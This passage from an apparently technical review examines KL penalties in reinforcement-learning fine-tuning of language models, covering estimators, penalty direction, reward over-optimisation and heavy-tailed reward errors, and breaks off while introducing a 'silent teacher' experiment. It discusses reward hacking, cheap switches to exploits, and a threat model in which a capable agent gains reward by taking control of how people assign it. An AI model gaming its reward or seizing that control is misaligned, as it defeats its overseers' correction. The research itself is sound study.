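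The other reason is that training ends. For a pass-or-fail reward, let p be the current success rate and s the change in the log-odds of success since the start. The slope of the objective with respect to the log-odds is

p(1 − p) · (1 − β · s)

Raising the success rate from 10% to 95% changes the log-odds by about 5.1. With a β of 0.02, the penalty at that point cancels only 10% of the reward's gradient. The optimum is at a log-odds change of 50, but progress becomes very slow as p approaches 1 because the factor p(1 − p) becomes tiny. If the run stops at 95%, the developers' decision to stop has limited the policy far more than the penalty has.

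Hubinger and colleagues likewise conclude that explicit penalties often give much the same result as stopping training once the policy reaches a chosen KL. They regard early stopping as KL regularisation too, but do not think the formal Bayesian result covers it.

Policies can also miss the optimum in different ways. Dymetman gives an example with five possible outputs, three of them valid. One policy is valid 93% of the time and keeps the valid outputs in their original proportions. Another is valid 98% of the time but gives the same output 88% of the time. When β is below about 0.064, the second policy scores higher, although it is much less like the filtered model. When a model can only approximate the optimum, lowering β therefore favours this kind of concentration, known as mode collapse.

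Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, measured such a departure in a transformer with about 100,000 parameters. They trained it without a KL penalty on 64 single-digit multiplication problems, using a checker that accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer to each. Wrong answers made up 12.8% of the starting model's accepted responses, and the tilted optimum would preserve that share. After training, the share fell to 2.5% when the accepted wrong answer was different for every problem. When it was the same for every problem, the share averaged 16%, ranging from 2% to 56% across runs. At three times the learning rate, the share rose by 60 percentage points on average.

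Li and colleagues trace the difference to parameters shared across prompts. Accepting a wrong answer on one problem makes that answer more likely on the others, and rejecting it makes it less likely. This dependence disappeared when they gave each problem its own parameters. The experiment shows that reward training need not act as a filter, but the model is very small, and the experiment does not show how much a penalty would have corrected.

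### The effective β

Implementation details can change the strength of the penalty without changing the β in the configuration file. Suppose a response of 1,000 tokens has a total KL of 10 nats. With a β of 0.02, a penalty on the total KL subtracts 0.2 from the reward. If the implementation averages the KL over tokens but does not divide the reward by the token count, the penalty is only 0.0002, and the effective β is 0.00002.

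Averaging over response length does not change the balance between the reward term and the penalty when it applies to both. The GRPO loss, as given in *Off-Context GRPO* (2026), divides both terms by response length, so within a given response they shrink by the same factor. Longer responses do get less weight per token than shorter ones.

GRPO divides the reward by its standard deviation but does not divide the KL penalty. With a pass-or-fail reward and a success rate of p, this widens the gap between a correct and a wrong answer from 1 to 1/√(p(1 − p)). As the policy improves from a 50% success rate to 99%, the gap grows from 2 to about 10, so a nominal β of 0.02 goes from acting like 0.01 to acting like 0.002. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) analyses repeated GRPO updates with the penalty and proves that the success rate converges to a value above that of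 the reference model. That value depends on β and on the reference model's success rate.

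## Direction and estimation of the KL penalty

The standard penalty is a reverse KL, averaged over the policy's own responses. A forward KL penalty would have a different optimum. Training code cannot sum either divergence over all possible responses, so it estimates the penalty from samples. Some common estimators give the right value but the wrong gradient.

### Mode-seeking and mass-covering

Textbooks call reverse KL "mode-seeking" and forward KL "mass-covering", where a mode is a peak in a distribution. Suppose a target distribution over five outcomes has two peaks, with probabilities 0.48, 0.01, 0.02, 0.01 and 0.48, and only two approximations are available. The narrow one gives 0.96 to the first outcome and 0.01 to each of the others, while the broad one gives 0.2 to each of the five.

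| Approximation | Reverse KL, KL(approximation \|\| target) | Forward KL, KL(target \|\| approximation) |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0.62 | 1.54 |
| Broad | 1.31 | 0.73 |

The broad approximation often produces outcomes that are rare under the target, so its reverse KL is higher than the narrow one's. Forward KL is higher for the narrow approximation because it puts almost no probability on the second peak.

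This disagreement arises only because neither approximation can match the target. A distribution that matched both peaks would have zero divergence in both directions. *kl collapse*, a short online note, points out that the textbook intuition comes from fitting simple shapes, such as a single bell curve, whereas a language model can represent many peaks.

### The target set by a reverse KL penalty

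GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that this intuition does not carry over to reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. The target in the five-outcome example is fixed in advance, but in reinforcement learning the penalty helps define the target, so changing the penalty's direction changes the distribution that the policy is trained to match. With a reverse KL penalty, the target is the tilted distribution.

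GX-Chen and colleagues trace mode collapse to two properties of this target. It magnifies small differences in reward, so with a β of 0.001, a reward advantage of 0.01 multiplies a response's odds over another by about 22,000. It also keeps the reference model's odds between equally rewarded responses, so lowering β never makes a rare correct solution more likely relative to a common one.

Keeping those odds is a fault only if the aim is to cover all correct solutions evenly. A policy meant to stay predictor-like should keep them. If the reference model produces two correct solutions equally often, the optimum under a pass-or-fail reward also gives them equal probability, so *kl collapse* goes too far in claiming that binary rewards "structurally forbid" diversity.

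*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that, with a KL penalty, the optimal policy gives a non-zero probability to every response that the reference can produce. This appears to contradict GX-Chen and colleagues' result that the penalty does not prevent mode collapse. Both results are correct, because a response can have a non-zero probability, such as 10⁻²⁰, that is too small for it to be sampled in practice.

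Training can also concentrate the policy more than its target requires. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this pressure to the reward term and argues that the KL penalty only opposes it. For example, in a simple policy with one adjustable score per response, the expected gradient moves each score in proportion to the response's probability times its advantage. If two correct responses have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, the first response's score rises three times as fast, so the gap between their scores widens even though their rewards are equal. The paper proposes dividing each reward by the probability of the outcome, which cancels this difference in speed.

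GX-Chen and colleagues instead change the rewards so that the target itself is more even. Two responses y and z are equally likely at the optimum when

R(y) − R(z) = β ln[π_ref(z)/π_ref(y)]

Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), takes a good response that is common under the reference and raises the rewards of rarer good responses until this condition holds. With a β of 0.1, a correct response that is nine times rarer than the common one needs a reward bonus of 0.22. GX-Chen and colleagues report better diversity without a loss of quality, both in language models and in models that generate molecules. MARA increases diversity by overriding the reference model's odds, so a more diverse policy is not always more predictor-like.

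### The target set by a forward KL penalty

With a forward KL penalty in place of the reverse one, a Lagrange multiplier gives the optimum

π*(y) = β π_ref(y) / (λ − r(y))

where the constant λ makes the probabilities sum to one and is larger than the highest reward. Two responses with the same reward again keep their reference odds, so changing the direction of the penalty does not spread probability among correct answers. GX-Chen and colleagues likewise conclude that both directions tend to give concentrated targets in common settings.

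Unequal rewards have a milder effect under forward KL than under reverse KL. If two essays start out equally likely and score 0.9 and 1.0, then with a β of 0.02 the better one ends up about 10 times as likely as the other under the forward penalty and 148 times as likely under the reverse penalty.

The two directions differ most in how they treat rare behaviours. Suppose that a behaviour occurs once in a million responses under the reference and has a reward of 1, while everything else has a reward of 0. Its share of the optimal policy's responses is then:

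| β | Reverse KL penalty | Forward KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0007% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 2% | 90% |
| 0.05 | 99.8% | 95% |
| 0.02 | Almost 100% | 98% |

Under the forward penalty, the ordinary responses keep a share of about β and the rare behaviour takes the rest, even if the reference produces that behaviour only once in a trillion responses. A forward penalty therefore limits forgetting but does little to stop the policy from adopting something the reference almost never does. A reverse penalty can keep such a behaviour rare if β is large enough, but at a small β it lets the behaviour replace nearly everything else.

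### Two experiments on direction

In *Unlocking Reasoning Capabilities in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning Exploration*, Deng, Wei and colleagues (2025) argued that reverse KL keeps the policy from adopting solutions that the base model rarely finds. Their algorithm, Rewards-Aware Policy Optimization (RAPO), replaces the reverse penalty with a forward one and adds an entropy bonus. It also flattens the reference distribution, especially for responses with low rewards. A variant, RAPO-light, omits the flattening.

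Their theoretical argument is that a policy trained with a reverse KL penalty can never give probability to a response that has none under the reference model. Language models assign every token some probability, so this does not happen in practice, but the argument still matters for responses that are extremely rare under the reference.

Deng and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen2.5, Alibaba's open model, on about 8,000 mathematics problems, with a penalty coefficient of 0.001. They tested the models on the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) and measured pass@1024, the estimated chance that at least one of 1,024 attempts at a question is correct.

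| Method | 3B, 2024 | 3B, 2025 | 7B, 2024 | 7B, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 64.6% | 60.0% | 77.7% | 64.6% |
| GRPO with reverse KL | 65.6% | 64.6% | 74.4% | 65.7% |
| RAPO-light | 66.1% | 70.6% | 68.8% | 80.0% |
| RAPO | 63.0% | 65.3% | 80.9% | 71.4% |

The paper's highlighted gains use whichever RAPO variant did better in each column. RAPO-light is the closer test of direction alone. With the 7B model, it scored the equivalent of about two questions lower than GRPO on the 2024 exam and about four higher on the 2025 exam. These differences are weak evidence because each exam had only 29 or 30 questions.

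The full method compared more favourably on the hardest questions. On questions that the 7B base model had failed in all 2,048 attempts, RAPO reached 35% for 2024 and 48% for 2025, against 25% and 17% for GRPO. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that the advantage shrinks when the model has only a few attempts.

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, measured the divergence in both directions. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DAPO, a variant of GRPO without a KL penalty, and stopped at the checkpoint with the best validation score. They then continued training from that checkpoint, using it as the reference model, with β set to 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 or 1.

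After 100 more steps, the reverse KL was much smaller in the runs with a higher β. The forward KL also fell as β rose, but far more slowly. Forward and reverse KL are nearly equal when two distributions are close, so a large gap suggests that the policy had stopped producing some of the reference model's responses. Dropping half of them can add as little as 0.69 nats to the reverse KL.

None of the four coefficients gave stable improvement. At 0.1 or below, the validation score eventually fell, and at 1 it stayed stable but did not improve. Huang and colleagues had more success when they included one correct response from the reference model in every group of training samples, so that the policy kept training on solutions it might otherwise have stopped producing. This change, combined with a modified importance ratio, raised the model's average accuracy on AIME 2024 from 37% to 43%.

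### Three estimators

The usual estimators come from a 2020 note by John Schulman, one of the inventors of PPO. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, write them in terms of a ratio that divides the reference model's probability by the policy's. With ρ = π_ref/π, they are

k1 = −ln ρ

k2 = ½ (ln ρ)²

k3 = ρ − 1 − ln ρ

Each estimator is averaged over samples from the policy. The expected value of k1 is the reverse KL by definition, so k1 is unbiased. k3 adds the term ρ − 1, whose expected value is zero because ρ has an expected value of exactly 1 under the policy, so k3 is also unbiased. k2 is biased, but the bias is small when the distributions are close.

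The extra terms in k3 are meant to reduce variance. k1 is negative for any response that is less likely under the policy than under the reference, but k3 is never negative. The table shows the average and, in brackets, the standard deviation of a single sample when the reference gives "yes" and "no" a probability of 0.5 each.

| Estimator | Policy at 0.6 and 0.4 | Policy at 0.9 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
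| True reverse KL | 0.020 | 0.37 |
| k1 | 0.020 (0.199) | 0.37 (0.66) |
| k2 | 0.020 (0.004) | 0.28 (0.34) |
| k3 | 0.020 (0.005) | 0.37 (0.67) |

If the reference gives two answers a probability of 0.5 each and the policy gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the standard deviation of k1 is about 36 times that of k3. If the policy instead gives them 0.9 and 0.1, k3 is slightly noisier than k1. Liu and colleagues therefore reject the claim that k3 is a strictly better estimator. When the policy gives an answer a probability of 0.0001 and the reference gives it 0.5, the ratio ρ of the reference probability to the policy probability is 5,000, so one rare sample can dominate the average.

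In *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) identify k3 with the unnormalised KL divergence, which also works for quantities that do not sum to one. For probability distributions, it equals the ordinary KL divergence.

### How a correct value gives a wrong gradient

Training uses the gradient of the penalty, and the parameters affect the average of an estimator k in two ways. They change the value of k for each response, and they change which responses the policy produces. The product rule gives one term for each:

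∇E[k] = E[∇k] + E[k · ∇ln π]

The vector ∇ln π is the direction in parameter space that makes a response more likely. Putting k in the reward treats it as a fixed number, which produces only the second term of the gradient. Putting k in the loss produces only the first term, because automatic differentiation does not pass through the sampling step. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) works through both placements and credits Yunhao Tang and Rémi Munos with earlier proofs that some of them are biased.

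For the reverse KL, the full gradient is

E[ln(π/π_ref) · ∇ln π]

Putting k1 in the reward gives exactly this gradient. Putting k1 in the loss gives E[∇ln π], which is zero because the probabilities always sum to one. The reference model does not appear in this expression, so at any β the penalty only adds noise and does not hold the policy near the reference.

Putting k2 in the loss gives the correct KL gradient, even though k2 is a biased estimator of the KL value. The derivative of ½ (ln ρ)² is ln(π/π_ref) · ∇ln π, and averaging this over the policy's samples gives the gradient of the KL. Liu and colleagues prove this and recommend either k1 in the reward or k2 in the loss.

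GRPO puts k3 in the loss. Its derivative is (1 − ρ) · ∇ln π, and the 1 contributes nothing on average. What remains is

−E[ρ · ∇ln π] = −Σ π_ref · ∇ln π = ∇KL(π_ref || π)

with the sum taken over all possible next tokens. This is the gradient of the forward KL. GRPO's penalty therefore has the value of a reverse KL but pulls the policy in the way a forward KL would.

The yes-or-no example shows how much the placement of the KL penalty matters. The table gives the pull on the log-odds of "yes" when the policy's probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1 and β is 1. A positive number means a pull towards the reference.

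| Placement | Average pull |
|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | 0.20 |
| k2 in the loss | 0.20 |
| k1 in the loss | 0 |
| k3 in the loss | 0.40 |
| k3 in the reward | −0.20 |
| k3 in both | 0.20 |

In this case, putting k3 in the reward pushes the policy away from the reference. The policy outputs "no" less often than the reference does, so k3 is 2.39 for "no" and 0.14 for "yes". The reward penalty is therefore larger for "no", which makes it even rarer. Putting k3 in both the reward and the loss restores the missing term and gives the correct gradient.

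### Tokens and whole responses

Whether a gradient is correct also depends on whether it is meant to reduce the KL at each token or over the whole response. Suppose the policy and the reference both start with A or B with equal probability. Their next-token distributions are the same after A but diverge by 2 nats after B. The KL for the whole response is then 1 nat, and the policy can reduce it by choosing B less often. If the divergence after B stayed the same, minimizing the whole-response penalty alone would cut the probability of B from 50% to about 12%.

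A token-level penalty would discourage the disagreement after B but would not change the first token, because the policy and the reference agree at that point. Over a long chain of thought, a policy can therefore move towards openings that lead to unusual text without being penalised for choosing them.

Liu and colleagues treat the whole response as a single action, so their result for k2 applies to the probability of the whole response. Computing k2 separately for each token and summing the results gives a loss with the reverse KL gradient at each token, but it misses the effect of early tokens on later ones. The forward KL result for k3 also applies at the token level. In Shah and colleagues' derivation, the forward KL compares next-token distributions after prefixes generated by the policy, whereas a forward KL for whole responses would use prefixes from the reference model.

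This distinction affects how to interpret the experiments on direction. Deng and colleagues describe their baseline as GRPO with the reverse KL penalty used for DeepSeek-R1, which is k3 in the loss. If they implemented it that way, the baseline already had a forward KL gradient at each token. RAPO's estimator is ρ ln ρ − ρ + 1, also calculated on the policy's samples. Its gradient multiplies ∇ln π by −ρ ln ρ, which does not give the forward KL gradient. The next table compares the factors for a single token, without RAPO's flattening of the reference. A positive factor makes the token less likely.

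| ρ, reference probability divided by policy probability | k1 in the reward | k3 in the loss | RAPO's estimator in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 6.9 | 1.0 | 0.007 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | −1.6 | −4 | −8.0 |
| 50 | −3.9 | −49 | −196 |

The first row describes a token that the policy produces a thousand times as often as the reference. k1 resists this strongly, k3 much less, and RAPO's estimator hardly at all. The last row describes tokens that the policy has nearly abandoned, and there the order is reversed. RAPO and its baseline therefore differ in how strongly they resist new behaviour, but comparing them does not isolate the effect of using forward rather than reverse KL.

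Huang and colleagues attribute the persistent forward KL to reverse KL being mode-seeking, but this explanation has the same problem, because their main runs also used k3 in the loss. A more likely cause is that the penalty can act only on responses the policy still samples. If the reference often begins with a certain method and the policy now does so once in a thousand responses, about 98% of groups of 16 samples will contain no example of it. The success of adding responses from the reference fits this explanation. Huang and colleagues repeated the runs with k2 and saw the same pattern in validation scores, but they do not report the two divergences for those runs.

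### How the placements perform in training

Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH, a collection of competition problems, with the starting model as the reference. They tried β values of 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1, and sampled five responses to each problem. Their tests included other mathematics problems and college physics, chemistry and biology.

| Placement | Gradient for the whole-response reverse KL | Result in training |
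|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | Correct | Stable, with the best scores |
| k3 in the loss | Biased | Stable, with lower scores |
| k1 in the loss | Zero on average | Often unstable |
| k3 in the reward | Biased | Partial or complete collapse at every β |

With k1 in the loss, Llama became unstable at every β except 0.1. Qwen was stable at 0.05 and unstable at 1, but the paper's text and figure caption give conflicting results for 0.1. The stable Qwen runs performed much like training without a penalty, as expected, since the penalty's gradient averages zero. Shah and colleagues suggest that the added noise destabilized the other runs.

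At a β of 0.05, k1 in the reward outperformed k3 in the loss for both models. The average relative improvement was 6% on mathematics and 19% on the science subjects for Qwen, and 16% and 4% for Llama. In another set of Qwen runs, with a β of 0.1, putting k1 or k3 in both the reward and the loss also outperformed k3 in the loss alone. Mathematics results were still best with k1 in the reward, and science results were best with k3 in both places.

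These results support using a correct gradient, but they do not fully separate its effect from that of penalty strength. Scores fell as β rose with both stable placements, and the same β can produce pulls of different strength. In the yes-or-no example, k3 in the loss pulls twice as hard as k1 in the reward. Some of k1's advantage might therefore come from a weaker effective penalty. Tuning β separately for each placement, or comparing runs at the same measured KL, would be a fairer test.

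The placement with the higher scores was also not clearly the better anchor. Shah and colleagues found that the forward KL from the base model to several Qwen checkpoints was lower with k3 in the loss. The policy's entropy was lower with k1 in the reward, so its responses were less varied. They do not think either measurement explains the difference in scores.

Even the best placement of the KL penalty can be worse than no penalty. When the same team trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 to predict the inputs and outputs of short programs, the run without a penalty scored higher than the runs with a β of 0.1.

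### Samples from an older policy

The gradients above assume that the current policy produced the samples, but the policy often changes before the training code has used all of them. If the old policy gave a token a probability of 0.2 and the current one gives it 0.1, the token appears twice as often in the samples as it would under the current policy. Multiplying its contribution by the importance ratio, here 0.5, corrects for this.

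When k1 is in the reward, PPO applies the ratio automatically because the ratio multiplies the whole advantage. When an estimator is a separate loss term, the programmer has to add the ratio, and Liu and colleagues find that implementations commonly leave it out. Zhang and colleagues identify the same mismatch in GRPO's KL term and correct it in a framework called Regularized Policy Gradient (RPG).

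The correction also repairs the gradient. Let w be the importance ratio. Differentiating w · k gives

w · ∇k + w · k · ∇ln π

which contains both terms of the product rule. This holds even when the samples are fresh, because w is then equal to 1 but its derivative is not zero. As Shah and colleagues explain, multiplying either k1 or k3 by the ratio for each token therefore gives an unbiased gradient of the token-level reverse KL.

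An exact correction for whole responses is harder because it needs the product of all the token ratios, which can become extreme. If each of 1,000 tokens has a ratio of 1.01, the product is about 21,000. Shah and colleagues note that this makes the estimate very noisy for long responses, so practical implementations use token-level ratios and accept some bias.

Zhang and colleagues report that one version of RPG scored up to 6 percentage points higher than DAPO on AIME 2024 and 2025. That version also limited extreme importance ratios and updated the reference model during training, so the corrected KL term may not account for the whole gain.

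Stale samples are most common in asynchronous training, where some machines keep generating responses while others update the policy. Shah and colleagues tested this setting by training Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target, at three high levels of asynchrony and with a β of only 0.005. Training remained stable with k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss, but it was unstable with the other two placements and without a penalty.

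Qwen2.5-7B showed the same pattern on MATH, and k1 in the reward again gave better final scores than k3 in the loss. A small penalty prevented the instability in these runs, even though none of the four placements had an unbiased gradient for the whole-response KL.

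## How much the penalty protects against a wrong reward

Ziegler and colleagues added the KL penalty partly to keep the policy generating text that the reward model could score reliably. How well this works depends on the kind of error in the reward, how far the policy moves from the reference model, and whether the reference model is itself safe to stay close to.

### Reward over-optimisation

When a policy maximises an imperfect reward, its score can keep rising after its responses have started to get worse. Researchers call this reward over-optimisation. It is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

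Measuring over-optimisation requires many human ratings, which are expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human raters with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model from the InstructGPT work. They used its labels on 100,000 pairs of responses to train "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against a proxy and used the gold model only to check the results.

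They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with PPO. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The KL divergence of best-of-n from the starting model is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so it grows very slowly. Writing d for the square root of the KL, Gao and colleagues found that the gold score followed

best-of-n: d · (a − b · d)

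reinforcement learning: d · (a − b · ln d)

where a and b are fitted separately for each method and depend on the proxy. They chose the first formula using values of n up to 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000, or about 10 nats.

Both curves rise to a peak and then fall. According to the formulas, best-of-n loses its entire gain at four times the KL of the peak, and reinforcement learning at about 7.4 times. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL.

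Gao and colleagues ran most of their reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. When they added one and varied its coefficient, the gold score at a given KL did not measurably change. The penalty made training settle at a smaller KL, so it affected the gold score much as stopping earlier would. The proxy score at a given KL rose, which widened the gap between the two scores. This is consistent with the penalised objective, which favours more proxy reward per nat of KL and does not include true quality.

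The result comes from one setting, and Gao and colleagues warn that it may be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. They also found that reinforcement learning reaches a far higher KL than best-of-n for the same amount of optimisation, so judging how over-optimised a policy is from its KL requires knowing the training method.

### What a given distance allows

A standard inequality explains much of this behaviour. For any quantity h that depends on the response, and any positive number t,

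E_π[h] ≤ (1/t) · ( KL(π || π_ref) + ln E_ref[exp(t · h)] )

where E_π averages over the policy's responses and E_ref over the reference model's. The KL limits how far the policy can raise the average of h, provided that very large values of h are rare enough under the reference.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) applies the inequality to the true reward. If that reward follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ under the reference, choosing the best t shows that a policy with a KL divergence of K nats from the reference can raise the average true reward by at most σ√(2K). Tilting achieves this gain when the policy optimises the true reward directly.

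They add a second limit, which depends on the preference data. In their model, every response has an independent normal reward, and a comparison provides information only about the two responses in it. M comparisons therefore cover at most 2M responses. If a fraction p of all responses are relevant to a given prompt, the policy is choosing the best of roughly 2pM candidates, and its gain is at most

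σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM))

With p equal to 1, the logarithm is 13.3 for 300,000 comparisons and 15.6 for 3 million. Ten times as much data therefore allows only about 2.3 more nats of useful optimisation and raises the limit on the gain by 8%.

The independence assumption is unrealistic, since a neural reward model generalises from one response to similar ones. The formula's predicted dependence on data still fitted experiments well, explaining between 97% and 99% of the variation. In these experiments, a 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the labels, and the proxies had up to 4 billion parameters. The experiments used best-of-n sampling and direct tilting, so the same law may not hold for a policy trained by gradient updates.

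*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) applies the inequality to the error in the reward instead. If the error is normal with a standard deviation of 1, a policy at 8 nats can have an average error of up to 4. How close it gets to this limit depends on how it was trained. In the paper's comparison of nine training methods, all without an explicit KL penalty, three reached their best held-out reward at 32 to 34 nats, with gains over the starting model of 0.79, 0.94 and 1.43.

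### Heavy-tailed errors

The inequality gives no protection when the average of exp(t · h) is infinite for every positive t. This happens when the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values become rarer more slowly than any exponential. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that some policies can then obtain arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the base model. It also shows that with light-tailed errors, the optimal policies become arbitrarily useful as the KL penalty is relaxed.

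When a reward's error has a heavy tail, a policy with a small KL from the reference can gain a lot of reward without improving in quality. Suppose the error is unrelated to quality and exceeds any value t above 1 with probability 1/t³. A policy samples from the reference 99.9% of the time and otherwise samples only from the reference's responses with errors above one million. Those responses make up 10⁻¹⁸ of the reference's output, but the policy's KL is only about 0.034 nats because it uses them so rarely. Its average reward rises by about 1,500, but its average quality does not change. Raising the threshold to one billion increases the KL to 0.054 nats and the gain in reward to 1.5 million. If the error were normal with a standard deviation of 1, a KL of 0.034 nats could raise its average by at most 0.26.

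Increasing β does not solve this problem, because the penalised objective has no maximum at any β. The normalising constant of the tilted distribution is the average of exp(reward/β) under the reference model, and here that average is infinite for every β.

Kwa and colleagues searched for extreme scores in existing reward models and found that the errors looked light-tailed. They caution that heavy-tailed distributions are common in other applications and may appear in future rewards. Capping the reward removes the problem of heavy tails, and a checker that awards only 0 or 1 is already capped. But a capped reward can still be wrong, and a policy can switch entirely to an exploit that has probability q under the pretrained model with a KL divergence of only ln(1/q) nats.

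Light tails do not guarantee improvement either. In the simplest model of a flawed proxy, the proxy score is the true reward plus independent noise. If both are normal with equal variance, each extra point of proxy score brings half a point of true reward on average, and the true reward never falls. Gao and colleagues point out that their gold scores fell, so either their noise had a different distribution or something other than selection on noise contributed to the fall. Perhaps the proxy's errors are concentrated in kinds of text that the starting model seldom writes.

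### Chi-squared divergence

A different measure of distance can rule out the policy in the heavy-tailed example. The chi-squared divergence is

χ²(π || π_ref) = E_ref[(π/π_ref − 1)²]

Squaring the ratio puts a very large penalty on responses that the reference almost never produces. The policy that draws 0.1% of its responses from the extreme tail has a KL of 0.034 nats but a χ² of about 10¹².

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw et al., 2024) argues for this divergence. It assumes that the proxy and the true reward have a positive correlation r under the reference policy. For agents that act over many steps, the paper compares occupancy measures, which record how often a policy takes each action in each state. For a language model that gives a single response, the occupancy measure is the distribution over responses.

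With both rewards rescaled to have a standard deviation of 1 under the reference, the guarantee is

true gain ≥ (1/r) · ( proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²) )

The proof splits the proxy into r times the true reward plus √(1 − r²) times a remainder that is uncorrelated with the true reward. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the policy can raise the average of the remainder by at most √χ². Subtracting √(1 − r²) times this maximum from the proxy gain and dividing by r gives the bound.

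With a correlation of 0.9 and a proxy gain of one standard deviation, the true gain is at least 0.63 standard deviations if χ² is 1 and at least 0.14 if χ² is 4. If χ² is 9, the bound is negative, so a true gain is no longer guaranteed. The argument assumes finite variances but not exponential tails, so it covers many heavy-tailed errors for which a KL penalty fails.

Chi-squared divergence is difficult to use with long responses because it is at least e^KL − 1, which exceeds 10⁴³ at a KL of 100 nats. A tight limit on it would also prevent large legitimate improvements. If the reference solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, a policy that always solves it has a chi-squared divergence of at least 999.

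Both divergences measure distance from the reference, so they are useful only if the policy should stay close to it. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, note that the success of KL penalties in language models depends on having a good enough reference policy. For sequential tasks that lack such a policy, they instead correct the reward using people's preferences between the trained policy's behaviour and a reference policy's.

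### Imitators and the people they imitate

*RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) examines a more basic problem with the reference model. Developers may trust the people who wrote the training text to avoid certain actions, but the penalty measures distance from a model that imitates those people, so a policy can stay close to that model and still behave very differently from the people it imitates.

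A person might choose a particular action only once in a billion times, while an imitator gives it a probability of one in a thousand because its training data are too limited to show that the action is so rare. The imitator is still good by the usual standard, since KL(person || imitator) is only about 0.001 nats. A policy that always takes the action has a KL divergence of 6.9 nats from the imitator but 20.7 nats from the person. If the person would never take the action, the divergence from the person is infinite.

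Cohen and colleagues prove that KL(policy || person) can be infinite even when KL(policy || imitator) and KL(person || imitator) are both arbitrarily small. Pretraining makes KL(person || imitator) small, which ensures that the imitator gives reasonable probability to whatever people do. It does much less to ensure that the imitator gives low probability to actions people never take.

### Little constraint in new situations

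Their main theorem shows that this problem would remain even with an ideal imitator. They model that imitator with Solomonoff induction, a theoretical prediction method that considers every hypothesis a computer program can express. A hypothesis whose program is n bits long starts with a weight of 2⁻ⁿ. The method then adjusts the weights according to how well each hypothesis predicted the data, and the imitator's prediction is the weighted average of the hypotheses' predictions.

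Let E be an event that happens now for the first time. Let U be the function that the agent maximises, such as its total reward, and let v be any value below the highest it could expect to achieve. The theorem states that some policy achieves more than v from this point on while its KL from the imitator is at most about

Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(v · ξ) + d bits

where K is the length of the shortest program for the item in brackets, ξ is the probability that the imitator gave to the history so far, and d is a constant that covers the code for a search procedure. One bit is about 0.69 nats.

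The proof adds an exception to each hypothesis about the person: once E happens, search for a policy with a value above v and follow it. The exception makes the hypothesis's program at most Δ bits longer, so the modified hypothesis starts with at least 2^−Δ of the original's weight. Because E had never happened before, both versions made the same predictions about all past data, and their relative weights did not change. Once E happens, the modified hypotheses together still hold at least 2^−Δ of the total weight, and they all predict the high-reward policy. The imitator therefore gives any course of action at least 2^−Δ times the probability that the high-reward policy gives it, which limits the KL to Δ bits.

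The agent incurs this KL divergence only once, however long it goes on acting. Before E, it can copy the imitator without adding any divergence and save its whole KL budget for later. If the exception took 100 bytes of code, Δ would be 800 bits, or about 555 nats. That is a large divergence for a short reply, but a policy that averaged only 0.02 nats per token would exceed it over 32,768 tokens.

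Training the imitator on more data makes it more accurate in familiar situations, but the amount of data does not appear in the bound. More data can still affect the bound indirectly, because simple events are more likely to have already happened, so the first new event may take longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that this effect is extremely weak. The complexity of the simplest event still to come eventually grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, including the logarithm of the time elapsed. For example, reaching a time step that is a large round number is a simple new event, because even a large round number can have a short description.

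The theorem shows that a high-reward policy exists within the budget, but not that training would find it. Even if training found it, the policy would be dangerous only if pursuing near-maximal reward is dangerous. Cohen and colleagues argue that this is plausible for a very capable agent, which might get the most reward by taking control of how people assign it.

Total variation distance, which adds up absolute differences in probability, does worse than KL, so they do not conclude that KL is a particularly bad choice. Under a limit on total variation distance, the best policy increases the probability only of actions that are optimal for the flawed reward, even when the reference is the trusted person's exact policy. A finite KL at least guarantees that anything impossible under the reference stays impossible.

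### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested whether a real model behaved similarly by training a policy to play a teacher talking to a student. The base version of Mixtral, an open language model, generated the student's lines and was also the reference model for the teacher. After each student reply, a sentiment classifier gave the teacher a reward between 0 and 1, with higher scores for more positive replies. Each episode ended at 256 tokens.

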